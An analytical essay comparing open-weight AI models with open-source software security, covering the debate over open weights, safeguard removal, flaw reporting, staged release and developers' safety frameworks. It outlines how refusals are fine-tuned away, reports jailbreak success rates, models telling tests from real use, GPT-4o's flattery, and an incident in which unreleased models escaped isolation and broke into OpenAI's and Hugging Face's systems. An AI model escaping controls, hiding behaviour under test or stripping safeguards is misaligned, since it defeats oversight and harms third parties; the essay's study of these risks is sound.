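The open letter *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* was a response to Kimi K3, a Chinese open-weight model that had come close to the best American ones at a fraction of the cost. According to Axios' *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei says he does not support open-weight AI ban* (2026), the American government was weighing measures including sanctions on some Chinese laboratories. Constantin (2026), in *Nvidia, Microsoft, Meta back open AI. OpenAI didn't*, counted 25 signatory companies on the first day, not including OpenAI, Anthropic or Google. Two days earlier, Axios' *OpenAI and Anthropic unite against open models* (2026) had reported that both companies were warning policymakers about powerful open-weight models. OpenAI and Google signed that weekend, but Anthropic did not. Willison (2026), in *Open letters about AI development*, counted 235 signatories by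 2 August. They include Mozilla, Red Hat, Redis and Elastic, which all had a part in the history that the letter cites.

The signatories argue that outsiders improved open-source software by studying and changing it, and that outsiders can likewise test AI models, find their weaknesses and develop safeguards. They add that closed models can fail in ways nobody outside can detect, and that defenders need models as capable as the attackers'. They also make a large concession in the text that Microsoft published: "Once released, the weights are beyond the original developer's control". They admit that modified versions are hard to trace or reverse, but conclude that governments should respond to demonstrated harms instead of prohibiting open weights.

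Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, replied three days later on Anthropic's website. He opposed a ban and agreed that open weights widen access and strengthen competition in some uses. But he rejected the claims that they necessarily make safeguards easier to develop or help defenders more than attackers. He gave the example of biology, where a capable model might help someone make a dangerous virus quickly, while a vaccine takes years to develop and distribute. Amodei wanted mandatory safety tests for every sufficiently capable model, open or closed. Anthropic sells access to closed models, so it would gain from restrictions on free rivals, as he acknowledged. Nvidia has the opposite interest because it sells the chips that run open models.

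The Centre for Future Generations, a Brussels think tank, rejects the comparison between open-source software and open-weight AI. Its *Response to the European Open Digital Ecosystem Strategy* accepts that community review generally makes open-source software safer, but argues that model weights are different because nobody can recall them and users can remove their safeguards with little effort.

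The R Street Institute, an American think tank that favours free markets, defends the comparison in *Model Panic*, which cites Linux, Apache and OpenSSL as evidence that wide scrutiny "reliably produces" more resilient software. OpenSSL is a poor example, since hardly anyone was scrutinising it before Heartbleed. The institute's argument that restrictions are ineffective is stronger. Weeks after Anthropic limited access to Claude Mythos Preview, the security firms Vidoc and AISLE obtained comparable results on the same programs by running older open-weight models in parallel. Anthropic had already announced flaws in those programs, which made the search easier. Even so, withholding one model does not keep others from reaching the same ability.

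### A fix needs a willing user

In April 2025 OpenAI updated GPT-4o, a closed model, and outside testers found that it flattered users excessively and encouraged self-harm. OpenAI restored the previous version. Casper, O'Brien and colleagues (2026) point out in *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* that OpenAI could not have done the same with gpt-oss-120b, its open-weight model, which people were downloading more than three million times a month.

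Nobody can recall open-source software or open model weights after release. Old copies of OpenSSL stayed in use after Heartbleed, and many PHP servers may never be patched. But server owners have a reason to install a fix because it protects them, while a criminal who uses a model to write malware has a reason to keep the old version. Releasing a safer model therefore does little to prevent deliberate misuse.

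The comparison holds up better for accidental faults. Tse, Galeev and colleagues (2026) note in *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* that a corrected model reaches only the companies that choose to adopt it, much as Google's Android fixes reached only the phones whose manufacturers passed them on.

### What outsiders can see

A programmer reading OpenSSL's code could find the lines that caused Heartbleed, but a model's weights contain no equivalent lines because its behaviour comes from billions of numbers acting together. Casper and colleagues write that researchers still lack a practical theory that predicts which abilities will emerge from which training data. The Open Source Initiative's *The AI Era Arcs Toward Openness* adds that without the data and code behind a model, users may be unable to fully audit or secure it. Raymond's argument about many eyes was already shaky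 for readable code, and it is weaker for weights.

Publishing weights helps people who test models. They can attack a model with the same tools a criminal would use, and can study its internal activity, which online services do not normally expose. The release of DeepSeek R1, a Chinese open-weight model, let independent researchers do safety work on a system close to the best available. Testing a model is more like fuzzing a program than reading its source, because it can reveal bad behaviour but cannot show that the model is safe in cases nobody tried. Tse and colleagues warn that advanced models increasingly distinguish tests from real use, so good behaviour under test is weaker evidence of safety than it was.

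### Training the safeguards away

Developers put safeguards in two places. Some are separate filters that check requests and answers, and anyone running the model can simply leave them out. Others are refusals that the developer trains into the weights. Removing those takes a little more work:

1. Someone downloads the model and gathers examples of harmful requests paired with helpful answers. Tse and colleagues cite research in which the model itself supplied the examples.
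2. They continue the model's training on these examples for a short time, a process called fine-tuning. The model stops refusing but keeps most of its other abilities.
3. They upload the altered model, so other people can use it without repeating the work.

Researchers have tried to make refusals harder to remove, but according to the *International AI Safety Report 2025* (2025), fine-tuning on fewer than 100 examples can undo these protections. The Centre for Future Generations found thousands of models with their refusals removed on Hugging Face, the main site for sharing models. Refusals can also weaken by accident when a company fine-tunes a model on harmless data.

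A more durable defence is to keep dangerous material out of the training data, since fine-tuning cannot easily add knowledge that a model never learned. Casper and colleagues describe a filtering method that used less than 1 per cent of the computing power needed to train the model but also discarded many harmless documents. OpenAI's filtering had little effect on gpt-oss. Filtering is harder to apply to hacking, because attackers and defenders need much of the same knowledge. Users can also include the missing information in their requests.

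Closed models have weaknesses too. Users find wordings that get past the refusals, and some vendors let customers fine-tune a model online, which can override its safeguards. The vendor can at least watch for abuse and close accounts. Krikorian (2026), whose company, Mozilla, signed the letter, doubts that this matters. *Is Open-Source AI Really the Dangerous Path?* argues that a laboratory can cut off only its own customers, and that the people Amodei worries about were never customers. That is too strong, because the espionage campaign that Anthropic uncovered in 2025 used Anthropic's own model, which is how the company was able to detect it. But attackers who lose an account can turn to an open-weight model, so closing accounts protects less as those models improve.

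### Who suffers from a flaw

In the earlier illustration of patch times, a vendor that bore a quarter of its customers' losses took 60 days to release a patch. When someone uses a model to defraud or attack a stranger, the victim is not the developer's customer and cannot respond by buying elsewhere. If the developer bears only a hundredth of the victims' losses, the same formula gives a patch time of 300 days.

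The difference from software is one of degree, because faults in either can harm users or other people. Servers infected with Code Red attacked other people's servers, and unprotected MongoDB databases exposed the customers of the companies that owned them. But GPT-4o's fault affected its own users, and OpenAI reversed the update. Customers are therefore likely to press AI developers about wrong answers, leaked data and unreliable behaviour, much as they pressed Microsoft. They have less reason to complain about help the model gives to criminals, and some prefer a model that refuses less. Competition for those users could weaken safeguards even while it improves reliability.

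### Who can repair a model

A volunteer protected Fedora's MongoDB users by adding one line to a file, and a small group could continue MySQL as MariaDB. Outsiders can fine-tune an open-weight model to change its manner or teach it a specialised task, but they struggle to remove something it has already learned. Retraining it from scratch requires the original data and enormous computing power. Even the developer may discover a mistake in its data filter only at the end of a long training run, and then have to start again.

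Large models are harder to misuse as well as to repair. Krikorian puts Kimi K3 at 2.8 trillion parameters, and Tse and colleagues expect that only well-resourced groups can run and fine-tune the largest models. That protection weakens if one of these groups publishes a version with the safeguards removed, or if someone offers that version as an online service.

### What carries over

Defaults still matter, although a determined attacker can remove them. Many users have neither the skill nor the incentive to strip out a model's safeguards, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026). A filter that is on by default will protect most of them from accidental harm, just as a database that accepts only local connections protects an owner who never opens its settings.

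The danger of shared components also applies to open-weight AI. The Open Source Initiative reports that about 200 models, or 0.01 per cent of those on Hugging Face, account for nearly half of all downloads. A bias or hidden weakness in one of them can spread to thousands of products, as OpenSSL's flaws did. Open models also earn little revenue relative to their use. The Open Source Initiative puts them at 20 per cent of use and 4 per cent of revenue, while Krikorian, citing the same Mozilla research, puts their share of the work at about a third. The companies behind the leading open models are far richer than OpenSSL's volunteers were, so the more relevant risk is that one of them loses interest, as Microsoft did with Internet Explorer after beating Netscape.

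In AI, as in software, users can learn more from the owner's policy than from the licence. Before releasing the weights of gpt-oss, OpenAI trained the model to perform malicious tasks to see how dangerous it could become. Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel observe in *Can open-weight models ever be safe?* that DeepSeek and Alibaba released the weights of models of similar ability within weeks, without publishing comparable tests. Licence terms that forbid harmful uses are also hard to enforce. Meta's ban on military use, for example, reportedly did not stop Chinese military researchers from using its models.

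### Reporting a flaw in a model

Outside testing helps only if testers can reach someone who will act. *Abuse Risks are Often Inherent to Product Features* (2025), a study of AI vendors' policies, found that 36 per cent of vendors had no channel for reporting flaws and only 18 per cent explicitly addressed AI security. Software vendors took decades to build such channels, and Longpre, Zhu and colleagues (2026) judge in *FLARE-AI* that AI is decades behind.

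"Flaw" here has a broader meaning than security researchers' "vulnerability". It covers any condition or behaviour that lets a system break a stated or implied policy on safety, security or other unwanted effects. A chatbot that encourages self-harm has a flaw even if nobody attacked it. The broader term matters because a software vendor can usually point to what its program should have done, while people disagree about what a model should refuse.

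Longpre and colleagues compared 12 reporting systems and consulted 49 experts from 32 organisations. Only three systems accepted anonymous reports. They found little evidence that AI developers shared reports with competitors, even when the same attack was likely to work on several models. A researcher who wanted to warn everyone had to fill in a different form for each:

| Reporting system | Whose models it covers | Required fields | Total fields |
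|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI (through Bugcrowd) | OpenAI's | 4 | 7 |
| Anthropic (through HackerOne) | Anthropic's | 5 | 9–20 |
| CERT/CC | Anyone's | 13 | 23–29 |
| MITRE ATLAS | Anyone's | 15 | 53 |
| FLARE-AI | Anyone's | 6 | 17–30 |

FLARE-AI is a proposed replacement for this duplicated work. It first asks whether the flaw has already caused harm, whether someone could exploit it on purpose, and whether it involves child sexual abuse material. In many places, possessing such material is a crime even when it is evidence, so the form directs people reporting it elsewhere. For other flaws, it asks only the relevant questions and produces one report, which the researcher can keep or send to several developers, coordinators and databases. The system does not store the reports, which avoids creating a single collection of unfixed flaws that thieves could steal.

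Longpre and colleagues have not yet measured whether the form leads to more reports or quicker fixes. They also leave for later work the flaws that spread when one company fine-tunes another's model, which is the usual situation with open weights. In that case the original developer can correct only its next release. *Securing AI*, from the Georgetown University research centre CSET, recommends that disclosures of machine-learning flaws do more to inform users as well as vendors. It also recommends including a working attack more often, because defenders may have no other way to tell whether their own version is vulnerable. These changes would bring AI disclosure closer to the old Bugtraq list, with the same risk of giving criminals usable attacks.

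### Releasing a model in stages

A developer cannot withdraw an open-weight model after release, so its main chance to prevent harm comes beforehand. *Beyond the Binary* (Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel, 2025) proposes tiered release, under which developers may open a model further as they produce stronger evidence that it is safe. Less capable models would face few conditions, while the most capable might be available only to approved researchers.

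Tse and colleagues, who work at the safety organisation Concordia AI and the Chinese developer Z.AI, turn the idea into three zones:

| Zone | Finding | What the developer does |
|---|---|---|
| Green | Risk is acceptable even if others strip the safeguards | Publishes the weights and documentation, and follows reports of problems |
| Yellow | Risk is tolerable only with further protection | Releases in stages, or gives vetted users limited access |
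| Red | The model crosses a limit for a danger such as biological weapons | Suspends release and reassesses |

To choose a zone, the developer should fine-tune the model as an attacker would and measure what that version can do. The developer should then compare the result with what people can already get elsewhere, since a model that offers nothing new adds little risk. This comparison can mislead if developers make it one release at a time. If each model raised the danger by 5 per cent over the last, which a reviewer might accept, ten releases would raise it by 63 per cent.

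Z.AI released GLM-5.3 in stages in August 2026. Vetted security partners tested the model first, then the company widened online access, and it published the weights after completing its safety evaluations. Tse and colleagues offer this as a model for others, but Z.AI is describing its own conduct, and the account includes no finding that changed the release. Staged release works much like the embargoes that PostgreSQL and PHP used, because it gives defenders time to prepare before everyone gets access. It also carries the risk that PHP's developers faced in October, since a partner who holds the weights can leak them.

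The hardest problem is that one developer's caution does not restrain the others. If one company places a model in the yellow zone, a rival may still publish an equally capable one, which then becomes the baseline for the next comparison. Amodei argued that safety testing would have to be global to be effective, with the Chinese government's participation. The framework from Concordia AI and Z.AI shows that at least one Chinese developer accepts the principle of holding back a dangerous model, but it is voluntary, and each developer judges its own releases.

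## What has open-weight competition done to AI safety practice so far?

At the end of 2026, OpenAI, Anthropic and Google make the strongest AI models, all of them closed. The challengers publish their models' weights. Krikorian names DeepSeek, Alibaba, Moonshot and Mistral as laboratories whose open-weight models approach the best, and Z.AI belongs on the same list. Some companies release both closed and open-weight models. OpenAI published the weights of gpt-oss in August 2025, Google offers the open-weight Gemma models alongside its closed Gemini models, and Meta released the weights of Llama 4 in 2025.

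### How far behind are the challengers?

An incumbent has little reason to respond to a rival that is years behind. *Open-weight models*, a running list of measurements by the research group Epoch AI, put the average lag of open-weight models at about three months in October 2025 and at four months for those released since January 2026. Epoch AI equates the four-month gap with the difference between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5.

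*How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, from the British government's AI Security Institute (AISI), covers hacking, where a small lag is more worrying. AISI gave each model 70 tasks and five attempts at each, then found closed models with similar scores and counted the months between the releases. Z.AI's GLM-5.2, released in June 2026, matched Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.3-Codex, which were four months older. The second test was a 32-step attack on a simulated company network, which would take a human expert about 20 hours. GLM-5.2 got as far as Claude Opus 4.5, which was almost seven months older.

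| Measured by | Date | Ability | Lag behind closed models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI | October 2025 | General | About 3 months |
| Epoch AI | May 2026 | General | 4 months |
| AISI | January to September 2025 | Hacking | 6 to 10 months |
| AISI | July 2026 | Hacking | 4 to 7 months |
| Epoch AI | October 2026 | Hacking | 6 to 7 months |

These figures do not show a steady trend, and they depend on the test used. *How far behind are open models?* found a lag of four to six months on tests with public questions but eight to ten months on tests with private ones, perhaps because developers can prepare for public questions. GLM-5.2 had not matched the large jump in hacking ability that AISI saw in two closed models in April 2026. CAISI, the American government's AI testing centre, judged that GLM-5.2 was probably the most capable open-weight model for hacking when it was released, but well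 behind the strongest closed American models.

Even a model six months behind the leading ones can do damage. Epoch AI reported in October that GLM-5.3 had produced working attacks on six Firefox releases, at roughly $1,000 each, from security fixes that Mozilla had published but not yet shipped to users. Mozilla's Jesse Ruderman had worried about this delay in 2011, when exploiting it took a skilled attacker.

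AISI describes the lag between closed and open-weight models as time for defenders to prepare. OpenAI predicted in a cybersecurity plan that the most advanced hacking abilities would not stay with a few American laboratories for long, and called for wider access to defensive tools. Expected competition therefore gives closed developers a reason to let defenders use a new model first, as Anthropic did with Claude Mythos Preview. Closed rivals that catch up give them the same reason, so open weights are not the only cause.

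### Why OpenAI published weights, and how it tested them

Before gpt-oss, OpenAI had not published the weights of a language model since GPT-2. In *OpenAI launches its first open model in years*, Goldman (2025) explains the release by quoting chief executive Sam Altman's remark that the company had been on the "wrong side of history" about open source. Altman said this less than two weeks after DeepSeek released R1 in January 2025. The timing and the stated reason suggest that an open-weight rival influenced OpenAI's decision.

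In July 2025 Altman postponed the release of OpenAI's open-weight model, a week before it was due, for more safety tests. The Decoder's *OpenAI delays release of open-weight model indefinitely over safety concerns* (2025) quotes Aidan Clark, a research leader at OpenAI, as writing, "This one can't be deprecated." The model came out on 5 August, about three weeks late. Moonshot had published Kimi K2 in the week of the postponement, so OpenAI may also have wanted to see how its model compared, though it cited only safety.

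Developers such as Google and Meta had mostly tested whether their open-weight models refused harmful requests, which reveals little about an altered copy. In *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*, Wallace, Watkins and colleagues (2025) instead imitated an attacker with skilled staff and a computing budget of at least a million dollars. This attacker could retrain gpt-oss but not build such a model from scratch.

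1. They continued the model's training and rewarded it for complying with unsafe requests. Refusals fell almost to zero, while its general abilities held up.
2. For biology, they trained it to research questions with a web browser and gave it practice at finding mistakes in laboratory procedures, its weakest skill.
3. For hacking, they trained it on 264 competition puzzles and kept the professional-level puzzles for testing.
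4. They compared the altered versions with three open-weight rivals and with o3, a closed OpenAI model that the company had judged to be below its "High" danger level.

The altered model was somewhat better than the open-weight rivals in biology, but mostly worse than o3:

| Biology test | Against open-weight rivals | Against o3 | Against human experts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Practical knowledge that is hard to look up | About level with Kimi K2 | About level | Better than four in five experts, worse than their consensus |
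| Mistakes in published procedures | Slightly better than DeepSeek R1 | Worse | Below the median score of 42% |
| Mistakes in unpublished procedures | Clearly better | Worse | Below 36.4%, a score that one expert in five beat |
| Long questions about making a biological weapon | Too close to separate | Worse | Above the experts' 20% |

Training the model for hacking helped little. The altered model scored three percentage points below o3 on the professional puzzles, and no model got through any of five simulated networks without help. Wallace and colleagues estimated that the altered model would need 367 attempts at each puzzle to solve three-quarters of them. An attacker studying a copy of a program could make that many attempts, but one trying to go unnoticed on a live system could not.

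According to OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025), the company's Safety Advisory Group concluded that the model did not reach the High level even after this training. Outside reviewers had made 22 recommendations about the method and marked 12 of them as urgent. OpenAI acted on 11, including nine of the urgent ones.

Rivals also affected the result by changing the models OpenAI used for comparison. The first was DeepSeek R1, and the biosecurity organisation SecureBio found that the altered gpt-oss generally did better. During testing, Alibaba released Qwen 3 Thinking and Moonshot released Kimi K2. OpenAI added both and concluded that gpt-oss did not significantly advance what people could already download. If anything, the comparison overstated the added risk from gpt-oss, because OpenAI had not given the rivals the same harmful training. Wallace and colleagues still warned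 that many such small advances could add up to a dangerous level.

Open-weight competition led OpenAI to publish weights, which made a demanding test necessary, but it also made part of that test easier to pass. The finding that gpt-oss was below the High level did not depend on rival models.

### Clauses about competitors

A safety framework is a developer's published rules for which tests and safeguards a model needs before release. Under OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, a model with High capability, which could significantly increase existing risks of severe harm, needs adequate safeguards before release. A model with Critical capability, which could create a new kind of severe threat, also needs them during development.

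The three leading closed developers have all written exceptions for the conduct of their competitors:

| Developer | Version | What a competitor's conduct can change |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | October 2024 | Anthropic may lower its safeguards if another developer passes a danger threshold without equivalent ones, but must acknowledge the overall risk and press the American government to regulate |
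| Google DeepMind | February 2025 | Whether Google adopts its own protocols may depend on whether other developers adopt similar ones |
| OpenAI | April 2025 | OpenAI may adjust its safeguards if another developer releases a High or Critical system without comparable ones |

OpenAI's clause applies only after the company has rigorously confirmed what the competitor did. The change must also not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm, and OpenAI must announce it publicly and keep its safeguards stricter than the competitor's. OpenAI's *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025) presented the clause as a response to shifts among the leading developers. Fortune (2025) reported that the clause drew criticism.

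Suppose 100 people try to misuse a closed model and its safeguards stop 90 of them. If 60 of those 90 can switch to an equally capable open-weight model, the safeguards prevent only 30 attacks but cost the developer as much as before. Removing them would still allow 30 more attacks, so the first condition should rule that out unless nearly everyone can switch. The condition about staying stricter than the competitor offers little protection when the competitor publishes weights, because anyone can strip out an open-weight model's safeguards.

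OpenAI does not appear to have used the clause, since doing so would require a public announcement and there is no sign of one. The clause's trigger may already have occurred, because OpenAI had treated GPT-5.3-Codex as High for hacking and GLM-5.2 matched that model on AISI's shorter tasks. Under another rule, the Safety Advisory Group may consider the risk that other companies' models already create when it decides whether safeguards are sufficient, and the rule does not require OpenAI to announce that it has done so.

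Anthropic loosened its framework in February 2026. Earlier versions committed it to holding back a model whose safeguards were not ready. The new version separates what Anthropic will do regardless of others from what it thinks the whole industry should do. Anthropic argued that if careful developers paused alone, those with the weakest protections would set the pace. That argument applies to closed rivals as much as to open-weight ones, and Anthropic also cited a political climate unfavourable to regulation.

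Google DeepMind expanded its safety framework in September 2025 to cover the risks that a model might manipulate people or resist human control. Google attributed the changes to research and experience with earlier versions, so they are poor evidence of pressure from rivals.

The clauses themselves cannot all be reactions to DeepSeek's success. Anthropic's came three months before R1, when closed developers were each other's strongest competitors.

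### What made OpenAI tighten its rules

The largest recent change in OpenAI's conduct followed a security failure. In July 2026 the company was testing how well some unreleased models could hack, with their safeguards reduced to reveal their full abilities. According to OpenAI's *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II*, the models got around the controls meant to isolate them and broke into parts of OpenAI's research systems and those of Hugging Face. Nobody had told them to attack Hugging Face. Constantin (2026) reported in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* that OpenAI had not been monitoring the model that escaped because the company had underestimated the model's abilities.

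A second warning came in August. OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) announced that the company could not rule out Critical hacking ability in a different model, Astra, which was still in development. On 18 August, OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) described the response:

- OpenAI had stopped one kind of training, reinforcement learning, for two weeks on the models it planned to release. Its largest planned training run of that kind remained on hold.
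- It isolated risky work more strictly from the internet and from its other networks.
- It began running detectors on a model's internal activity at every step, with more powerful systems to investigate anything suspicious. If staff cannot show within 30 minutes that an urgent alert is false, they are expected to pause the work.
- It estimated that this monitoring adds about 20 per cent to the cost of the computing it covers.

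OpenAI's *Path to Astra* confirmed the Critical rating on 1 September. In November, OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* announced that four outside organisations would work inside the company to test its models and safeguards. EconoTimes' *OpenAI tightens model safeguards after security incident* (2026) reported that OpenAI was by then monitoring every internal use of its models that involved tools.

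By the tests for cause that apply to Microsoft's reforms, open-weight competition clearly did not prompt OpenAI's changes. OpenAI gave the break-in and Astra's abilities as its reasons and did not mention a competitor. The changes came within weeks and began in the research systems that had failed, much as Code Red and Nimda led Microsoft to change its web server. Pressure from cheaper open-weight rivals would have given OpenAI reason to avoid the delay and the extra computing cost.

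The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t* reported that Hugging Face used GLM-5.2, an open-weight model, to help protect itself during the attack. Hugging Face's chief executive, Clem Delangue, argues that a system that stops one attack can stop millions more. A critic, Papadatos, replied that attackers adapt faster than defenders, since a criminal gang can change tactics in a week and a hospital cannot.

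### Did the challengers take up the same practices?

Safety practice varies widely among open-weight developers, according to a July 2025 survey by Özcan and colleagues. Meta had published a safety framework, but the framework did not commit it to publishing assessments of its models against it, and Meta released Llama 4 without publishing one. Mistral had published only a scheme for filtering users' requests, though it had reportedly agreed to follow the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI.

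Among the Chinese challengers, Z.AI has since done the most on safety, with its risk framework and the staged release of GLM-5.3. Moonshot's models still face outside tests, because AISI announced that it would test Kimi K3 as soon as the weights were public.

Outside evaluators have found weak safeguards in the open-weight models. Safeguards barely hindered AISI's hacking tests in 2026. DeepSeek V4-Pro refused a few tasks, mostly ones that involved working out how a program functions without its source code, but complied after a few more attempts. At list prices, an attempt at the simulated company network cost about $1.19 with V4-Pro, $46 with GLM-5.2 and $85 with Claude Opus 4.5 or 4.6. In September 2025 CAISI found that an updated DeepSeek R1 complied with 94 per cent of openly malicious requests when testers used a common trick for getting past refusals, compared with 8 per cent for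 the American models it tested.

Closed models differ widely too. In January 2025 Cisco, in *Evaluating Security Risk in DeepSeek and Other Frontier Reasoning Models*, used an automated attack to try 50 harmful requests on each of six models:

| Model | Weights | Harmful requests that succeeded |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek R1 | Open | 100% |
| Llama 3.1 405B | Open | 96% |
| GPT-4o | Closed | 86% |
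| Gemini 1.5 Pro | Closed | 64% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | Closed | 36% |
| OpenAI o1-preview | Closed | 26% |

The two open-weight models did worst, but the four closed models spanned 60 percentage points, and the weakest of them was only ten points better than Llama. OpenAI made both the best and the worst closed models. The sample of 50 requests is small, and all six models are now old, but the pattern resembles Schryen's finding that a software vendor's policy mattered more than whether its code was open.

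Testing a maliciously altered copy of a model before publishing its weights is not yet a norm. OpenAI has done it and Z.AI's framework recommends it, but DeepSeek and Alibaba have gained users without publishing such tests.

### State laws

California's Transparency in Frontier AI Act (SB 53), in force since January 2026, requires large developers to publish a safety framework, report serious incidents within 15 days and protect employees who raise concerns. A developer that breaks its framework can be fined, so a vague promise, or one with an exception for what competitors do, carries less legal risk than a strict one.

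New York's RAISE Act, a similar law, takes effect on 1 January 2027. It covers developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue, gives them 72 hours to report a critical incident and sets fines of up to $1 million for a first violation (The Paypers, *New York RAISE Act*, 2026). An Illinois law will also require annual independent audits of large developers from 2028 (Morrison Foerster, *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI*, 2026).

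These laws have had a visible effect on paperwork. In May 2026 OpenAI published a second framework, the *Frontier Governance Framework* (OpenAI, 2026), to explain how its practices meet California's law and the EU's code. It uses legal definitions, such as thresholds for the computing power used in training, while the older framework still covers steps that go beyond the law. The company's stated reason and the timing both suggest that the legislation prompted the new framework.

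The laws do not exempt open-weight models, but New York's revenue threshold exempts small laboratories, however capable their models are. The White House has a voluntary scheme for reviewing some closed models for hacking risks, but The Next Web reported that it did not yet cover open ones. Incumbents may therefore face more scrutiny than challengers with weaker safeguards.

### Anthropic delays a training run

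On 30 November 2026, Anthropic's Dario Amodei announced in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* that the company had delayed the main training of its next model by at least six weeks, until January, to improve security and alignment (how reliably a model behaves as its developers intend). He wrote that no incident had prompted the delay. Anthropic had argued in February that a careful developer gains little by pausing alone, so the delay was a notable but limited exception to that position.

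If Anthropic was worried about open-weight competition, the six-week delay was a large sacrifice, about a fifth to a third of a lead of four to seven months. It also did little for safety. The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, estimated in *Reacting to Dario's 'We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2'* (2026) that the delay would postpone dangerous abilities by a median of two to three days, and Anthropic continued its smaller-scale research.

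According to *OpenAI proposes shared safety checks before labs build more capable AI* (2026), OpenAI argued that a lab that holds back alone can lose ground, and proposed that all developers show that their safeguards work before passing agreed limits. Amodei's proposals include waiting perhaps 60 to 90 days before using a much stronger model to help build the next one. If only closed developers waited, they could lose half or more of a four-month lead over the open-weight challengers.
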